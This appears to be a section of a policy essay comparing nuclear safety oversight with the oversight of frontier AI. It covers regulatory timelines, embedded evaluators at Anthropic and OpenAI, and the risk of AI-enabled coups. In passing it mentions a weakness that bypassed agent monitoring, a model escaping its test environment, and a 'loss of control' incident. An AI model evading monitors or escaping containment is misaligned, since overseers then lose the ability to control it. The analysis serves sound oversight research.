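Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in a skilled person's working time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimate that this length doubles roughly every four months, or 122 days. The table compares that doubling time with the time the law allows for a Board recommendation that the Secretary accepts. The higher figures include both 45-day extensions.

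| Stage | Days after the Board sends its draft | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary replies | 75 to 120 | 1.5 to 2 times |
| The Secretary sends a plan | 165 to 255 | 2.6 to 4.3 times |
| DOE completes the plan | 530 to 620 | 20 to 34 times |

Suppose that, in the example, a board's inspectors find a fault in the training data on day 30 and the board sends the ministry a draft recommendation that day. The ministry may comment until day 60, when the engineers start using the model. The ministry's reply is due on day 105 or, with an extension, on day 150, when the agencies receive their copies. A plan to fix the fault could arrive as late as day 285. A refusal could take longer to resolve. In the tritium case, 206 days passed between the Board's recommendation and DOE's second refusal, long enough for task length to more than triple.

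These figures are rough. METR, the nonprofit that developed the measure, said in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can do tasks 20 times as long is also not necessarily 20 times as dangerous. The trend could slow, but even with a doubling time of eight months, task length would grow about 4.5 times in 530 days.

The law sets maximum times, and the Board has quicker tools, such as warnings of an imminent threat and its inspectors' weekly reports. Formal advice would still work better for the cluster's fire protection or backup power than for the model, because in two years the building will still be there and the agencies will probably have replaced the model.

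A faster arrangement would set the required response before training starts, much as DOE's safety rule specifies in advance what a facility must do if its safety analysis may be wrong. The AI equivalent might require the program to switch off a model that had escaped its test environment and keep it off until the overseer agreed to resume its use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to the Board's resident inspectors. They are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Charnock and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that bypassed monitoring.

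The second trial followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), investigator Ryan Greenblatt later admitted that the field lacks good ways to oversee many agents working together.

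In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" as well. By the end of November both companies had begun to carry out their pledges, but neither had much to show publicly.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. It also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is a less reassuring choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant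 business with the laboratory they assess.

OpenAI set out its principles in September. They included time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, at around the time California sued the company. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI chose four assessors:

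- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test the four claims about subversion, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
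- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include every model in the government example. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

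Some of the terms are better than that suggests. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report, and can say publicly what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but criticises the company for falling short of the pledge.

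The Board's inspectors have firmer rights than any of these evaluators, because an act of Congress gives them access, while a company can end an evaluator's contract. In practice their difficulties look similar, since the host organisation decides what they need to see and neither group can stop its work.

Both also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. An engineer on the classified cluster who talked too freely could face prosecution, so the law would have to explicitly permit speaking to the overseer.

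#### Too few people

Few organisations can do this work, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The government in the example would compete with the companies for the same people, and each recruit would first need a security clearance. A growing civilian industry eased a similar shortage in American nuclear oversight. AI already has a large civilian industry, but it pays far more than a safety board could.

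Rules against conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The same rule for AI inspectors would be sensible, though it would put off some good candidates. The government could borrow staff from the program, as the French delegate does with CEA engineers, but borrowed staff might hope to return to the program.

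### When the government is the danger

A nuclear safety overseer assesses whether a plant could hurt people by accident, while others decide what the weapons are for. That division works less well for AI, because the model in the example could pass every safety test and still follow the minister's instruction to search the tax records of the minister's opponents.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in its report *AI-enabled coups* of an extreme case in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse, but AI systems could replace them.

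Forethought recommends more oversight of frontier projects, with technical experts in both the executive and the legislature. It also wants rules on legitimate use that would bar government AI from serving partisan interests, require armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought says a government planning a single centralised project should make the plan coup-proof. The longer version of *AI-enabled coups* covers alignment audits, dividing decision-making authority, and candidate rules for military, cyber and AI research uses.

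None of the four designs does much of this. The naval pattern fits worst, because it deliberately gives one director nearly complete control. An advisory board or regulator whose members the president appoints could hardly restrain the president. The example would need at least a record, held by someone outside the ministry, of who instructed the model to do what, and auditors who could check whether anyone had trained it to favour a particular official. The legislature would have to employ some of these people itself.

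Forethought's advice also conflicts with ordinary need-to-know secrecy, which is meant to keep the number of people with access small. Forethought recommends that developers share information about a model's abilities, and access to those abilities, with several independent groups, so that no small group has them alone. Limiting access is nearly always safer for a bomb design, but a very small circle is itself one of the hazards of a powerful model. A government would therefore have to clear more people than it would like, including some who owe their jobs to its opponents.

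A government may also control a frontier model without owning it. *Soft nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers how the United States might gain influence over AI companies through a series of policy measures, with outright ownership as a last resort. In a reply to a reader, one of its writers concluded that ownership of frontier AI "is not the same as control". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

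A legislature should define an overseer's remit by who decides how a model is trained and used. If the law covered only models that the government owns, a ministry could leave the cluster in a company's name and direct it through contracts and security rules. The legislature would be wise to write the definition itself, because DOE narrowed the Board's work in 2018 partly by redefining a few words.

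Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. This is sensible when a company runs the project, but in a state-run project evaluators could end up reporting to the operator. They would need a right to go to the legislature instead.

### Delay, leaks and false assurance

Much of this oversight need not slow a program down, because evaluators can test saved versions of a model while training continues. Officials who fear losing a race will still object to delays, but accidents cause delays too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "temporarily slowed model development" and caused great cost and delay to its research. Waiting for a licence does hold up the program, so the law could give the regulator a short deadline, perhaps two weeks for each stage, and enough staff and computing power to meet it. If the regulator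 missed the deadline, the law should not treat that as permission, because otherwise the program could get a licence by submitting its evidence late.

Leaks are a more serious concern for frontier AI than at a weapons plant. A visitor to PF-4 can remember a few facts about pits, but someone who copied the model's files would have most of what the program had built. On-site inspection reduces this risk because inspectors can work on the program's own computers and take nothing away. Other fields have long used similar restrictions. European banking inspectors get read-only access in a locked room, and the international inspectors who check for diversion of nuclear material keep to agreed "strategic points" in a facility. Such restrictions also let the host limit what inspectors learn, so the program should have to record every refusal, with its reasons, and send the record to someone who can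 overrule the refusal.

The most troubling objection is that a weak inspection could be worse than none, because people would relax. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, on METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the team, but thinks it will spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork. Dugway shipped live anthrax during years of inspections, which supports his doubts.

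An overseer can limit the damage by stating exactly what it tested and what it could not see, as Apollo and Transluce have negotiated the right to do. For work on the classified cluster, that statement would have to go to cleared legislators, who may have little time to read it. The overseer should at least never certify in general terms that the model is safe, because a minister could quote that on day 150 when distributing the copies.
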